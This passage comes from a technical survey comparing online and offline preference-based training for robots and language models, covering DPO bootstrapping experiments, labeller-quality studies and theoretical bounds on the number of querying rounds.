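Few direct methods in robot control seem to keep querying during training, so there is little other evidence to compare with PPL. CPL trains on a fixed set of labels. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (An, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) also uses a fixed set, and scores a policy by how closely its actions match those in the preferred clips. With labels from real people, this method matched or beat methods that use a reward model, and on tasks with many moving parts it beat offline reinforcement learning on the true reward.

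These results support dropping the reward model, but they involve no continuing queries. They also show that a direct method can do well with early labels if the clips already include useful behaviour. Likewise, with fixed labels, PPL reached 84% success on the bin-picking task using clips from policies that succeeded at most about half the time.

*Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) takes the opposite approach, using continuous human feedback to train a reward model that guides further reinforcement learning after people stop providing it. People rate an agent's behaviour in real time, and the program turns these ratings into comparisons between moments close together. It trains a separate reward model for each person, then combines their judgements into a shared model. In three environments, the shared model outperformed a reward that experts had designed by hand. PPL has no separate reward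 model to replace the labeller, so it depends more heavily on the labeller staying available.

That dependence is a practical problem because human labellers would have to answer questions in 1,000 separate rounds to reproduce PPL's schedule. *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* (2024) calls such frequent querying of people impractical and describes simulated labellers as a compromise. It instead uses a language model to judge the robot's behaviour. PPL's online results therefore show what a policy can learn when a labeller is always available, which few projects with human labellers could arrange.

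### Is there anything left to learn from old labels?

Cho and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to keep asking for preferences. A direct method fits the policy and the reward at the same time, so the finished policy is already the best one for the reward it implies, and further reinforcement learning on that reward would not change it.

For DPO, the argument takes one line. Putting its implied reward, $r = \beta \log(\pi / \pi_{\text{ref}})$, back into the formula for the best policy under the KL penalty gives

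$$\pi_{\text{ref}} \cdot e^{r/\beta} = \pi_{\text{ref}} \cdot \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} = \pi$$

Cho and colleagues conclude that a policy cannot improve meaningfully beyond the preferences in a fixed set of labels without new behaviour and new labels.

The algebra is correct if the reference policy and the strength of the penalty stay the same. If the developer makes the finished policy the new reference, training on the same reward changes the policy further. Suppose two replies start out equally likely and DPO raises one of them to 60%, or odds of 1.5 to 1. A second round multiplies the odds by 1.5 again, which raises the reply to 69%, and a third raises it to 77%. These extra rounds add no new information from labels. They only strengthen the existing preference, which helps if the policy ranked the replies correctly and does harm if it didn't.

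Still, a policy may be better at ranking replies than at writing them, which would make its own rankings worth training on. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, using two chatbots already trained with DPO. In each round, the chatbot wrote 16 replies to every prompt and scored them with its own implied reward. The highest- and lowest-scoring replies became a training pair for another round of DPO, with the current policy as the reference. Chen and colleagues also mixed in some preference pairs from the chatbots' original DPO training.

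They measured success on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a chatbot's replies with its own. The table gives win rates adjusted for length. Zephyr, with 7 billion parameters, started at 12.7%, and Llama 3, with 8 billion, at 18.2%.

| Source of training pairs | Zephyr, round 1 | Zephyr, round 2 | Llama 3, round 1 | Llama 3, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original pairs again | 13.4% | 5.0% | 20.2% | 21.0% |
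| New replies, judged by prompting the chatbot | 15.4% | 14.1% | 20.3% | 21.8% |
| New replies, ranked by the implied reward | 19.0% | 20.7% | 25.1% | 27.6% |

The first row supports Cho and colleagues. More training on the same pairs did little for Llama 3 and made Zephyr much worse in the second round. The last row contradicts the stronger version of their claim, because both chatbots improved by at least eight percentage points without new outside labels. Chen and colleagues tuned some settings on AlpacaEval 2, which may have inflated these gains, but they also found large improvements on a second benchmark.

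The implied reward also ranked the chatbot's own replies fairly well. On 500 pairs of Zephyr's replies, it matched GPT-4o's preference 69.8% of the time, compared with 62.4% for a separate reward model trained on the same 60,000 preference pairs and 65.6% for another trained on 555,000. With only 500 test pairs, the gap between the implied reward and the model trained on more data could be due to chance. The advantage may not extend to replies that Zephyr didn't write, since Chen and colleagues note that separate reward models generally do better across a wider range of tasks when they have plenty of data.

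But most of the improvement depended on a correction that the chatbot could not have found by itself. The implied reward favoured long replies so strongly that the winners were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losers. Chen and colleagues subtracted a small penalty for each character, chosen to make winners and losers about equally long. When Zephyr trained only on its own rankings, one round with the penalty raised its win rate to 18.9%. Without the penalty, it reached only 13.3%, hardly above where it started. The researchers knew about this bias and could measure it by counting characters. A bias towards confident but wrong answers would be much harder to remove without asking a labeller.

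Chen and colleagues also warn that training can collapse if the implied reward starts out poor, and they saw no continued improvement beyond three rounds. Early labels can therefore support more progress than the argument about static datasets implies, but not indefinitely. The experiment doesn't show whether fresh labels would have improved the chatbots further, because no run received them.

Robots gain less from this kind of bootstrapping. A chatbot trained with DPO already writes some good replies, so its 16 attempts probably include one worth reinforcing. A robot arm that has only flailed near a drawer has no good attempts to rank, and labels on its flailing provide little information about how to pull a handle. PPL's online runs start from that position, so the case for new labels is much stronger there than for a chatbot.

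## Separating new labels from new samples in language-model training

Many experiments that favour "online" training of language models use new replies but no new labels, as Chen and colleagues' bootstrapping does. A fixed model scores the replies, so the results show only the value of on-policy samples.

Four studies cover the main designs. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used a second language model to answer queries throughout training. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) and *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) each compared offline and online training on one fixed set of labels. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a frozen reward model for ordinary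 requests and an automatic answer checker for maths.

| Study | Offline training data | Who writes the online replies | Who picks the better reply online | New answers from the original labeller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Other models' replies, human labels | Current policy | PaLM 2-L, a large language model | None, but a new labeller answers throughout |
| Tang and colleagues | Existing replies, a gold model's labels | Current policy | A smaller model fitted to the same labels | None |
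| Swamy and colleagues | Existing replies, human labels | Policy at the start of the round | A reward model fitted to the same labels | None |
| Lanchantin and colleagues, requests | Starting policy's replies, a frozen model's scores | Current or recent policy | The same frozen model | None |
| Lanchantin and colleagues, maths | Starting policy's solutions, a checker's verdicts | Current or recent policy | The same checker | A verdict on every new solution |

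### A language model that answers every query

In Guo and colleagues' method, online AI feedback, the policy writes two replies to each prompt at every training step, a language model picks the better one, and DPO immediately updates the policy. The policy was the extra-small version of Google's PaLM 2, and the labeller was the large version. The labeller judged each pair in both orders because a language model may favour whichever reply comes first.

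Human raters preferred this policy to one trained with offline DPO on existing human labels. On summaries of online posts, the online policy won 64% of comparisons, lost 8%, and tied the rest. It won 59% and lost 20% on helpfulness, and won 60% and lost 4% on harmlessness. Two other direct methods improved about as much when trained online instead of offline. Offline DPO began to overfit its labels after about 3,500 steps, but this doesn't explain the human ratings, because Guo and colleagues picked the best version from each run.

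The comparison changes the labeller as well as the samples and the timing. To see how much the labeller matters, Guo and colleagues repeated the online summarization runs with smaller versions of PaLM 2 as the labeller. The table shows how often online DPO in these runs beat three policies that relied on early labels, as judged by Google's Gemini Pro. The last two columns show results against policies trained by reinforcement learning on frozen reward models, one fitted to PaLM 2-L's labels and the other to human labels.

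| Live labeller | Against offline DPO | Against frozen model, PaLM 2-L's labels | Against frozen model, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 35.8% | 41.3% | 50.4% |
| Small | 46.7% | 52.5% | 63.9% |
| Large | 82.1% | 82.4% | 87.5% |

With the extra-small labeller, online DPO lost to offline DPO, even though every label was fresh and every sample came from the current policy. Human raters scored the two almost equally, at 3.41 and 3.46 out of 5. Online training with the small labeller barely beat a policy that relied on early labels from the large one. Fresh labels from a poor labeller can therefore be less useful than old labels from a good one. The labeller quality needed for online training to match offline training varies, though. On the helpfulness task, with a bigger policy, online training with the extra-small labeller beat offline DPO 59% of the time.

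### The same advantage without new labels

Tang and colleagues avoided a change of labeller by having both arms learn from the labels of one 11-billion-parameter gold model, which relabelled four existing datasets. The offline arm trained directly on these labels with IPO, a relative of DPO that pushes the gap between two replies towards a fixed target instead of widening it without limit. For the online arm, the team fitted a 770-million-parameter preference model to the same labels. This model picked the better of two new replies from the current policy, which then trained on those choices with the same IPO loss.

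The gold model scored the results. Online training reached a higher peak score on all four datasets and generally did better at any given KL divergence from the starting policy. The advantage was larger for summaries and helpfulness than for harmlessness and Chat Arena, a collection of side-by-side chatbot comparisons. Better tuning is unlikely to explain the advantage, because Tang and colleagues tried many settings for the offline arm and only one for the online arm.

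Lanchantin and colleagues studied how new the samples need to be. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO and varied the number of updates between refreshes of the copy of the model that generates the replies. Training is fully online if the copy is refreshed after every update and offline if it is never refreshed. They also tested GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples a group of replies and reinforces each one according to how far its score exceeds the group's average.

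For ordinary requests, a frozen 8-billion-parameter reward model picked the highest- and lowest-scoring replies to each prompt. For maths problems, a program compared each answer with a reference answer. The table gives results from both sets of runs. GPT-4o judged the replies to ordinary requests, and the AlpacaEval 2 figures are win rates adjusted for length.

| Method and refresh interval | Maths (Math500) | Requests (AlpacaEval 2) | Requests (Arena-Hard) |
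|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4% | 32.0% | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO, never | 53.7% | 39.4% | 38.2 |
| DPO, every 100 updates | 58.9% | – | – |
| DPO, every 10 updates | 57.2% | 61.1% | 43.0 |
| DPO, every 5 updates | – | 58.5% | 49.8 |
| DPO, every update | 58.7% | 62.8% | 50.4 |
| GRPO, every update | 58.1% | 59.1% | 54.3 |

The gap between offline and fully online DPO on AlpacaEval 2 was 23 points. New labels don't explain it, because the same frozen model scored the replies in both arms. The replies don't have to come from the very latest policy. On maths, refreshing the policy that generates them every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing it constantly. On instruction following, that interval was unstable, and refreshing every ten updates scored seven points lower than fully online training on Arena-Hard, although the difference almost disappeared with an older GPT-4 judge.

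In the maths runs, the checker adds new information by acting as a labeller that is always available and nearly always right. The online policy therefore learns whether each of its new solutions is correct, while the offline policy gets labels only for the starting policy's solutions. The five-point gap on Math500 reflects the combined effect of new samples and new, accurate labels, which the experiment cannot separate.

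Training online against the frozen reward model also made replies longer, because the reward model gave longer replies higher scores. In the run that used only ordinary requests, accuracy on Math500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. When Lanchantin and colleagues mixed in maths problems scored by the checker, accuracy rose to 57.3% and the policy still improved on ordinary requests.

### Why old labels go further on new samples

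The advantage is puzzling in the runs with no new labels. A reward model learns everything it knows about a labeller's preferences from the labels, so it cannot contain more information about those preferences than the labels do. This is an instance of the data-processing inequality from information theory. If $P$ stands for the preferences, $D$ for the labels and $r$ for the reward model fitted to them, then

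$$I(P; r) \le I(P; D)$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Scoring new replies with $r$ adds nothing to the right-hand side. A direct method works from $D$ itself, so it should have all the information that the online method has.

Swamy and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning on a reward model ends at the same policy that a direct method finds in one step, provided that the reward model can represent exactly the rewards that policies imply and that training always finds the best fit.

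They then looked for a gap between online and offline training under conditions close to those of the proof. They trained policies to summarise posts, using Pythia, a family of open language models. The online and offline arms both used DPO with the same settings, and the reward model started from the same network and learned from the same human labels. In the online arm, the policy wrote 25 summaries per prompt and the reward model picked the best and worst. GPT-4o judged the results, and the online policies' win rates were still 10 to 12 points higher. The gap stayed about the same when the team used only a fraction of the labels, and a second pass over the offline pairs did not close it.

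#### Variety and quality of the replies

Tang and colleagues tested whether online training does better simply because the policy sees more varied replies. They saved every pair from an online run, about 128,000, and trained a new policy on them offline. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduced the online run almost exactly, and light shuffling did no harm, but training on them in random order worked little better than using the ordinary offline data on most of the datasets. With this loss, then, a pair is most useful while the policy still writes similar replies.

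Better replies didn't close the gap either. Tang and colleagues took pairs of replies from the final online policy, had the gold model label them, and trained the starting policy on them offline. The policy barely improved, even though the replies were very good and the labels were fresh ones from the original labeller. Offline training worked better when at least one reply in each pair came from the starting policy, because a policy learns little from a comparison between two excellent replies that it wouldn't write itself.

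This result is evidence against a simple argument for continuous querying. New labels on good behaviour are not enough for a direct method, because the current policy must also be able to produce that behaviour.

#### What happens to replies outside the pair

In Tang and colleagues' experiments, offline policies ranked 60% to 70% of the original pairs correctly, while online policies ranked fewer than half correctly but wrote better replies. This may be because the loss depends only on the difference between the two replies in a pair. Suppose training lowers the probability of the preferred reply from 2% to 1% and that of the rejected reply from 2% to 0.1%. The policy then favors the preferred reply more strongly, but 2.9 percentage points of probability have moved to replies outside the pair.

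Tang and colleagues found that preferred replies became less likely during training, and that the drop was largest in offline training. Offline training has no check on which replies gain the lost probability. In online training, those replies soon appear as samples, and the preference model scores them. The old labels already contained some information about those replies, and on-policy sampling uses it, so this doesn't violate the data-processing inequality.

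Tang and colleagues also tried a loss that only imitates the better reply in each pair. The online advantage persisted on most datasets, so the choice of loss does not fully explain it. With this loss, the shuffled pairs did about as well as the online run, so variety seems to matter more than order in this case.

#### Judging may be easier than writing

Swamy and colleagues suggest that the reward model learns a simpler rule than the policy. In a maze, a reward model only has to learn that reaching the exit without crossing a wall is good, while a policy has to learn the right turn at every junction. If simple rules take fewer labels to learn, the reward model will be more accurate than a policy trained directly on the same data. Reinforcement learning then only has to search the policies that are best for some simple reward, a much smaller set than all possible policies.

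Several results fit this explanation. A reward model that gave each summary a single score predicted unseen labels better than one that added up the policy's token probabilities, as DPO's implied reward does. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries nearly as well as one of equal size, which suggests that judging summaries is fairly simple. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely helped, so the gain probably doesn't come just from having more samples.

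If this explanation is right, the advantage should also vanish where judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this with two-word summaries, and online training added at most about one percentage point. When the reward was instead ROUGE-L, which counts the words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written reference, online training added nothing. To judge by ROUGE-L, a model has to have learned the reference for each post, and a model that has learned it could write it out.

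These tests support the explanation but don't settle it. Two-word outputs leave little room for improvement, and a reward model that failed to learn ROUGE-L for any reason would also produce no gain. Contrary to the explanation, Chen and colleagues found that a chatbot's implied reward ranked the chatbot's replies better than a separate reward model trained on the same labels. Swamy and colleagues found the separate model clearly better, although the implied reward also helped. The two teams used different models and tasks, so the advantage of a separate reward model may not be general.

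They also considered whether the gap arises because online training keeps the policy closer to its starting point. Both arms of their main experiment used the same penalty, so this can't explain the whole gap. They claim only that their own explanation has the least evidence against it.

### Where offline training holds up

Offline training sometimes comes close to online training. On Chat Arena, Tang and colleagues found that training on the shuffled online pairs came close to the online result, and that offline training with the imitation loss worked about as well as online training. Increasing the policy from 770 million to 11 billion parameters also narrowed the overall gap, though slowly. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) had earlier reported offline results comparable to those of a standard reinforcement-learning method, though it also reported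 that its approach did not deal with replies unlike those in the data.

Swamy and colleagues expect online training to have a larger advantage on long, multi-step tasks, where acting well is much harder than judging the outcome. Research agents, which answer questions by searching the web and reading pages, are a good test. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained one with 8 billion parameters entirely offline. They first trained it to imitate 33,000 example runs from proprietary models. The resulting policy then attempted a set of tasks several times, and a language model scored the attempts once. Finally, they trained the policy with DPO on about 21,000 pairs of better and worse attempts.

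OffSeeker answered 26.6% of the questions in BrowseComp-ZH, a benchmark of difficult Chinese web searches. WebSailor-32B, which is four times as large and used online reinforcement learning, scored 25.5%. WebExplorer-8B, which is the same size as OffSeeker and was also trained online, scored lower than OffSeeker on three of six benchmarks and higher on the other three, including BrowseComp-ZH, where it scored 31.8%.

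These results show that offline training can produce a competitive agent, but they don't rule out a benefit from online training. The systems differ in their data, and Zhou and colleagues report no online version of OffSeeker on these benchmarks. OffSeeker also gained most of its ability from the example runs, scoring 24.2% on BrowseComp-ZH before any preference training.

Comparisons within a single system give mixed results. Online reinforcement learning raised the score of WebSailor-v2, a later model with 30 billion parameters, from 28.3% to 44.1% on the same benchmark, but the score of DeepDive, which has 9 billion parameters, went from 15.7% to 15.1%. On tasks like these, the value of new samples evidently depends on the starting policy and the rest of the training recipe.

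### How much fresh labels add

Fresh labels did not contribute to the online advantage in the experiments by Tang and colleagues and Swamy and colleagues, or in Lanchantin and colleagues' runs on ordinary requests, because none of these experiments used new answers from the original labeller. To measure the contribution of fresh labels, an experiment has to keep sampling from the current policy in both arms and change only the source of the judgements.

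Guo and colleagues ran a similar test. They trained another online DPO policy, but used a frozen reward model fitted to PaLM 2-L's early labels to choose the better replies. When Gemini Pro compared this policy with the one trained on PaLM 2-L's labels throughout, it preferred the frozen-model policy less than 30% of the time. Online DPO with the frozen model still beat reinforcement learning on the same reward model.

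Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 70% win rate corresponds to a gap of 0.85 points, and the live-labelled policy's 82.1% win rate over offline DPO corresponds to a gap of 1.52. By this rough estimate, switching from a frozen reward model to a live labeller would account for at least 56% of the gap between offline DPO and online AI feedback.

But freshness accounts for only part of that 56%. Some of the loss arises because a reward model copies its labeller imperfectly, even on familiar replies. The live labeller also answered about 256,000 queries in the first 2,000 steps. And because offline DPO used human labels, the total distance includes the effect of changing the labeller. The estimate shows that live labelling can matter a great deal, but not how much of the benefit would remain with equal numbers of labels.

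Asghari and colleagues compared offline and periodic labelling, with equal numbers of labels and on-policy samples in both arms. Their comparison is cleaner evidence that fresh labels help independently of fresh samples. Tang and colleagues observed a likely reason, which is that their preference model became less accurate as the online policy moved away from the labelled replies.

The benefit of a live labeller also depends on the kind of label the developer requests. In *Direct Advantage Regression*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had a language model give each reply a numerical score instead of choosing between two replies. The scores agreed with human judgements more often than the choices did, and training on the scores outperformed both Guo and colleagues' method and online RLHF.

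*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) measures the labeller's contribution more directly. In its experiment, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 learns to write plans for alignment research experiments. A second copy of Haiku acts as the reward model and receives written comments during training from the larger Claude Opus 4.5, which acts as the expert. One baseline trains on Haiku's scores alone, and another uses the expert's score for every plan, which is too expensive for normal use. The paper reports how much of the gap between these baselines the method recovers and how many expert judgements it needs.

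## What theory says about how many rounds of querying are needed

Theorists have shown that, under simplified conditions, collecting fresh labels in a small number of rounds is often enough. In some settings a single round will do if the labelled behaviour is varied enough.

### Coverage, regret and sample complexity

Coverage describes how well the labelled behaviours span what a good policy would do. A simple measure uses ratios of probabilities. If a good chatbot would give a certain reply 50% of the time, and the policy that wrote the labelled replies gave it 1% of the time, the ratio for that reply is 50. The coverage number is the largest ratio over all replies, so lower is better. It is 1 if the good policy wrote the labelled replies itself, and infinite if the good policy sometimes gives a reply that the labelled data could never contain.

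Sample complexity is the number of labels needed to guarantee that the final policy performs within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best one. Regret is the total shortfall from the best policy over all of training. If the policies in 100 rounds average two points below the best policy, the regret is 200.

Regret and sample complexity are related, because regret divided by the number of rounds is the average shortfall. If regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds, the average shortfall shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$, and it takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds to bring it down to $\varepsilon$. Regret matters to a developer whose system serves users while it learns, but sample complexity is the better guide if only the finished policy counts.

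### Replies that the labels never include

Suppose the starting policy writes replies A and B but never C. Every label then compares A with B, and its probability under the Bradley-Terry model depends only on $r(A) - r(B)$. Consider two possible sets of true scores:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First possibility | 0 | 1 | −5 |
| Second possibility | 0 | 1 | 5 |

Both cases give every possible set of labels the same probability. A million labels would measure the gap between A and B very precisely, but they could not show whether C is the best reply or the worst. Any method that chooses a reply from these labels will choose wrongly in at least one of the two cases.

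A language model gives almost every reply some probability, but a very rare reply causes nearly the same problem. If C appears once in 100,000 replies, there is an 82% chance that 10,000 labelled pairs don't include it.

Labels can still be enough to rank an unseen behaviour if its score depends on features that it shares with labelled ones. Suppose a robot clip's score is a weighted sum of the robot's height and speed. Comparisons between clips that differ in height, and between others that differ in speed, reveal both weights. The weights can then be used to score a clip in which the robot is both higher and faster than in any clip in the data.

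### One round of labels after exploration

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use shared features to make the best theoretical case for early collection. In their algorithm, REGIME, the agent finishes exploring before anyone answers a query:

1. The agent acts without any reward until it has an accurate model of how its actions change the environment.
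2. It uses this model to find two policies whose behaviour differs most in a direction that earlier pairs have not covered. It repeats this search until it has $N$ pairs of policies.
3. It runs each pair once and records the results.
4. The labeller compares all $N$ pairs of recordings in one round.
5. The program fits a reward model to the labels and finds the best policy for it.

The theorem assumes that the reward at each step is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, with unknown weights, and that the labeller follows the Bradley-Terry model. The final policy is then very likely to be within $\varepsilon$ of the best one if the number of labels is at least of the order of

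$$\frac{\kappa^2 d^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

This leaves out logarithms and some factors that depend on the length of a run and the size of the features and weights. $\kappa$ measures how little a label reveals when one recording is far better than the other. It is the largest value of $2 + e^{x} + e^{-x}$ over the possible score gaps $x$. It is about 5 if the largest gap is one point and about 150 if the largest gap is five.

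Exploration still requires many recordings, though. In an environment with $S$ states and $A$ actions, the number of recorded pairs grows as $(S^2 A d + \kappa^2 d^2)/\varepsilon^2$. An earlier online algorithm that Zhan and colleagues use for comparison needs the same number of recordings, but also a label for every pair. With 100 states, four actions, ten features and a largest gap of one point, its bound on labels is about 155 times REGIME's. REGIME reduces only the number of labels, so it is most useful where recordings are easy to collect but labels are hard to get, as with a simulated robot. The recordings can also be relabelled for a different goal.

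This comparison is between two upper bounds, so it doesn't prove that every online algorithm needs more labels. An online algorithm could also explore without asking about everything it sees. The theorem does show that later rounds of querying aren't necessary for a good final policy when the features are known and the agent can reach every relevant kind of behaviour beforehand.

Zhan and colleagues name PEBBLE as a practical example of their approach. But PEBBLE collects preferences in repeated sessions, so its results don't test the single round of querying in the theorem.

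### Starting from a chatbot's own replies

A chatbot developer usually labels the starting policy's replies without a separate exploration phase. Kim and colleagues analyze this approach in a model where the best policy has the form $\pi_{\text{ref}} \cdot e^{\theta^\top \phi}$, with known features $\phi$ and unknown weights $\theta$. They prove that a method that only uses pairs from the starting policy needs on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ labels in the worst case to estimate the weights to within $\varepsilon$, where $C$ is a coverage number based on the features.

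Sampling new pairs from the latest policy in each round reduces this cost. Let $R$ be the greatest distance that the best weights could lie from the starting policy's. Ignoring constants and further logarithms, Kim and colleagues show that it is enough to use

$$\text{batch size} \approx \max\left\{\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\, C\right\}, \qquad \text{number of rounds} \approx \ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon}$$

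This is because each round improves coverage for the next. Their crude upper limit on the coverage number is $e^{2r}$, where $r$ is the current error in the weights. An error of 3 gives a limit of about 400. Halving the error lowers the limit to 20, and halving it again lowers it to 4.5, so labels from later rounds are much more informative.

For $R = 3$, $C = 400$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formulas give 40,000 labels for early collection and 3,600 for four rounds of 900 labels each. The formulas omit constants, so the absolute numbers are meaningless, but the example shows why a few rounds can recover most of the benefit. Both methods need a first batch of around $C$ labels, because neither can learn about good replies until the starting policy has produced some.

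Kim and colleagues also find that the batches needn't be equal. If coverage improves fast enough as the policy gets closer to the target, they recommend a large first batch to overcome poor coverage, smaller ones in the middle, and a large final batch for precision. *B-Pref* tested even, increasing and decreasing schedules, but not one like this.

Combining prepared data with online queries can reduce the number of rounds to two. In each round, half of the pairs come from the current policy and half from a fixed set of comparisons, which the developer designs before training to be informative about every feature. The number of labels then no longer depends on $C$. Designing the fixed set requires a calculation over every possible reply to every prompt, which is feasible for a small set of actions but not for open-ended text.

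### How few batches are enough

*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) studies the trade-off between regret and the number of labelling rounds. The researchers use randomness instead of REGIME's search for the most informative pair of policies, which they note is computationally intractable even for small environments.

In each step, their algorithm estimates the reward weights from the labels so far and draws a random set of weights around that estimate. The draws vary most in directions where the labels provide little evidence. A reinforcement-learning program then finds a good policy for the drawn weights, and the labeller compares that policy's behaviour with an earlier policy's. Over $T$ comparisons, regret grows roughly as $\sqrt{\kappa d^3 T}$. The guarantee assumes known features, Bradley-Terry labels and a program that finds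 a nearly optimal policy for any weights it receives.

A second version doesn't send each pair to the labeller at once. It stores new pairs until the information they could provide has grown by a factor of $1 + c$, and then requests labels in one batch. This raises the regret bound by a factor of about $\sqrt{1 + c}$ but limits the number of batches to

$$\frac{d}{\ln(1 + c)} \ln\left(1 + \frac{TB^2}{\lambda d}\right)$$

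where $B$ is the largest possible size of a run's total features and $\lambda$ is a setting of the algorithm. The table uses ten features, 100,000 comparisons and $B^2/\lambda = 1$.

| Growth in information before a new batch | Most batches needed | Increase in regret bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 966 | 5% |
| 100% | 133 | 41% |
| 300% | 66 | 100% |
| 900% | 40 | 216% |

Cutting the number of rounds from 100,000 to 133 therefore raises the regret bound by less than 50%. Ten times as many comparisons would require only 33 more batches. People can also answer a batch's queries in parallel instead of waiting for the robot between questions.

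The batches tend to get longer during training. With one feature, equally informative comparisons and $c = 1$, each batch is about twice as long as the one before, and 17 batches cover all 100,000 comparisons. The policy keeps changing during a batch, because the algorithm still draws new weights and finds policies for them. So batching interrupts labellers less often but saves little computation.

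The same reasoning applies to dueling bandits, a simpler problem in which a learner repeatedly picks two options and finds out which one wins. A task with only one step is a dueling bandit problem.

Batching doesn't reduce the number of labels needed in the worst case. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues cite a proof that achieving regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ can require a number of labels proportional to $T$. But their algorithm also picks the most informative pairs from each batch. When they trained a simulated cart to balance a pole, the version that picked its queries this way needed far fewer labels and reached the highest performance.

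Another version of the algorithm is for developers who only care about the final policy. It draws the random weights around zero instead of around the current estimate, so the labeller's answers never affect which behaviours it compares. A developer could therefore finish all the exploration first, then request every label in a single round. The guarantee requires about $\kappa d^3/\varepsilon^2$ labels. So in this setting too, one round is enough for a good final policy, and continuing to ask mainly helps the policies perform well during training.

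### When the policy stays near its starting point

Many algorithms with theoretical guarantees add a bonus for replies whose quality is uncertain, so that the policy tries them. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a KL penalty can make this bonus unnecessary. Its greedy method fits a reward model to all the labels collected so far and uses the best policy for that model under the penalty.

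The proof relies on a limit that the penalty places on the policy. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and the penalty has strength $\beta$, then for every reply

$$e^{-1/\beta} \le \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le e^{1/\beta}$$

At $\beta = 1$, the policy can make a reply at most 2.7 times as likely as it was at the start. The starting policy's replies therefore give fairly good coverage of everything the final policy might do, and there are no good replies beyond the starting policy's reach to look for.

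If the developer keeps collecting labels over $T$ rounds, regret (the total shortfall) grows only as $\log T$, so the average shortfall falls to $\varepsilon$ after roughly $1/\varepsilon$ rounds, ignoring a logarithmic factor. With a fixed set of labels that covers the starting policy's replies, the developer also needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ labels. Continuous querying therefore has no clear advantage in how the number of labels grows with the desired accuracy.

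The advantage could still lie in the constants, which grow very quickly as the penalty weakens. At $\beta = 0.1$, the limit on the ratio is about 22,000, and the bound for fixed labels includes a factor of $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, which makes the guarantee far too weak to justify a single batch. Wu and colleagues tested only the online method, with six possible actions and $\beta = 1$. Greedy sampling performed about as well as methods with a bonus, although its total regret was slightly higher.

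Their measure of success also includes the penalty, so the guarantee isn't much use for a task like Hopper's backflip, where the final policy has to be very different from the initial one.

*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) analyses a similar greedy method by an easier standard: the reward model must give the best reply the highest score, even if the policy's probabilities for the other replies are still wrong. Under Kang's assumptions, the expected error with early labels shrinks exponentially with the number of labels, so $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ labels are enough to reach an error of $\varepsilon$, up to a constant factor. With continuing labels, the total regret stays below a fixed limit however long training lasts.

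These strong guarantees depend on a demanding assumption that, under every reward function the model could learn, the best reply to each prompt beats all the others by at least some fixed margin. If that holds, there is little reason to keep querying once the reward model identifies the best replies.

A neural network with continuously adjustable weights cannot meet this condition in any useful way. If training can gradually change the network from preferring A to preferring B, the two replies must tie at some point, which the condition forbids. Kang notes that the reward class in the paper's simulations also violates the condition, because it includes a function that gives every reply the same score. The best reply was still easy to learn in those simulations, and regret in the online runs fell almost to zero well before round 100.

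Kang's bounds also don't show which timing is better. The proven rate for online labels is slower than the rate for early ones, by a factor of about 3,000 in the exponent if $\beta = 1$ and scores lie between −1 and 1. This is because the proof allows the changing policy to cover useful replies less well than the starting policy did, and doesn't account for the improvement in coverage that Kim and colleagues describe.

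### When some replies are much better than others

Bradley-Terry labels provide little information about a good policy if its replies are always compared with much worse ones. Suppose reply A scores 10, reply B scores 9, and the starting policy's usual reply scores 0. In a million comparisons with the usual reply, A would lose about 45 times and B about 123 times, so finding out that A is better would take a huge number of labels. Against another reply that scores 9, A wins 73% of the time and B wins 50%, so 100 comparisons for each would usually be enough.

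This is why the number of labels in many earlier bounds grows exponentially with the reward range, the gap between the best and worst possible scores. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, remove the exponential growth with a method called SE-POPO. (They are not the team that trained chatbots on their own implied rewards.)

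SE-POPO divides training into intervals, about one for each point in the reward range. In each query, the current policy generates one reply and a comparison policy generates the other. The comparison policy stays fixed during an interval, and the policy learned in that interval replaces it in the next. A bonus encourages the current policy to try replies that might beat the comparison policy's.

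Each interval improves the comparison policy by at least a fixed amount, even if it starts out weak. After enough intervals, it is close to the best policy, and labels can separate good replies from slightly better ones. The required number of labels grows as

$$\frac{d\,R_{\max}^{7}}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the reward range. The main theorem assumes that the probability of each preference is a weighted sum of $d$ known features and that the best policy isn't too far from the starting one.

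This result gives a reason to spread queries over training, because the later comparison policies don't exist at the beginning. But a range of ten points requires only about ten changes of comparison policy, not one after every label. The bound also improves only when the range is large, since, ignoring constants, $R_{\max}^{7}$ is smaller than $e^{R_{\max}}$ only above about 21 points.

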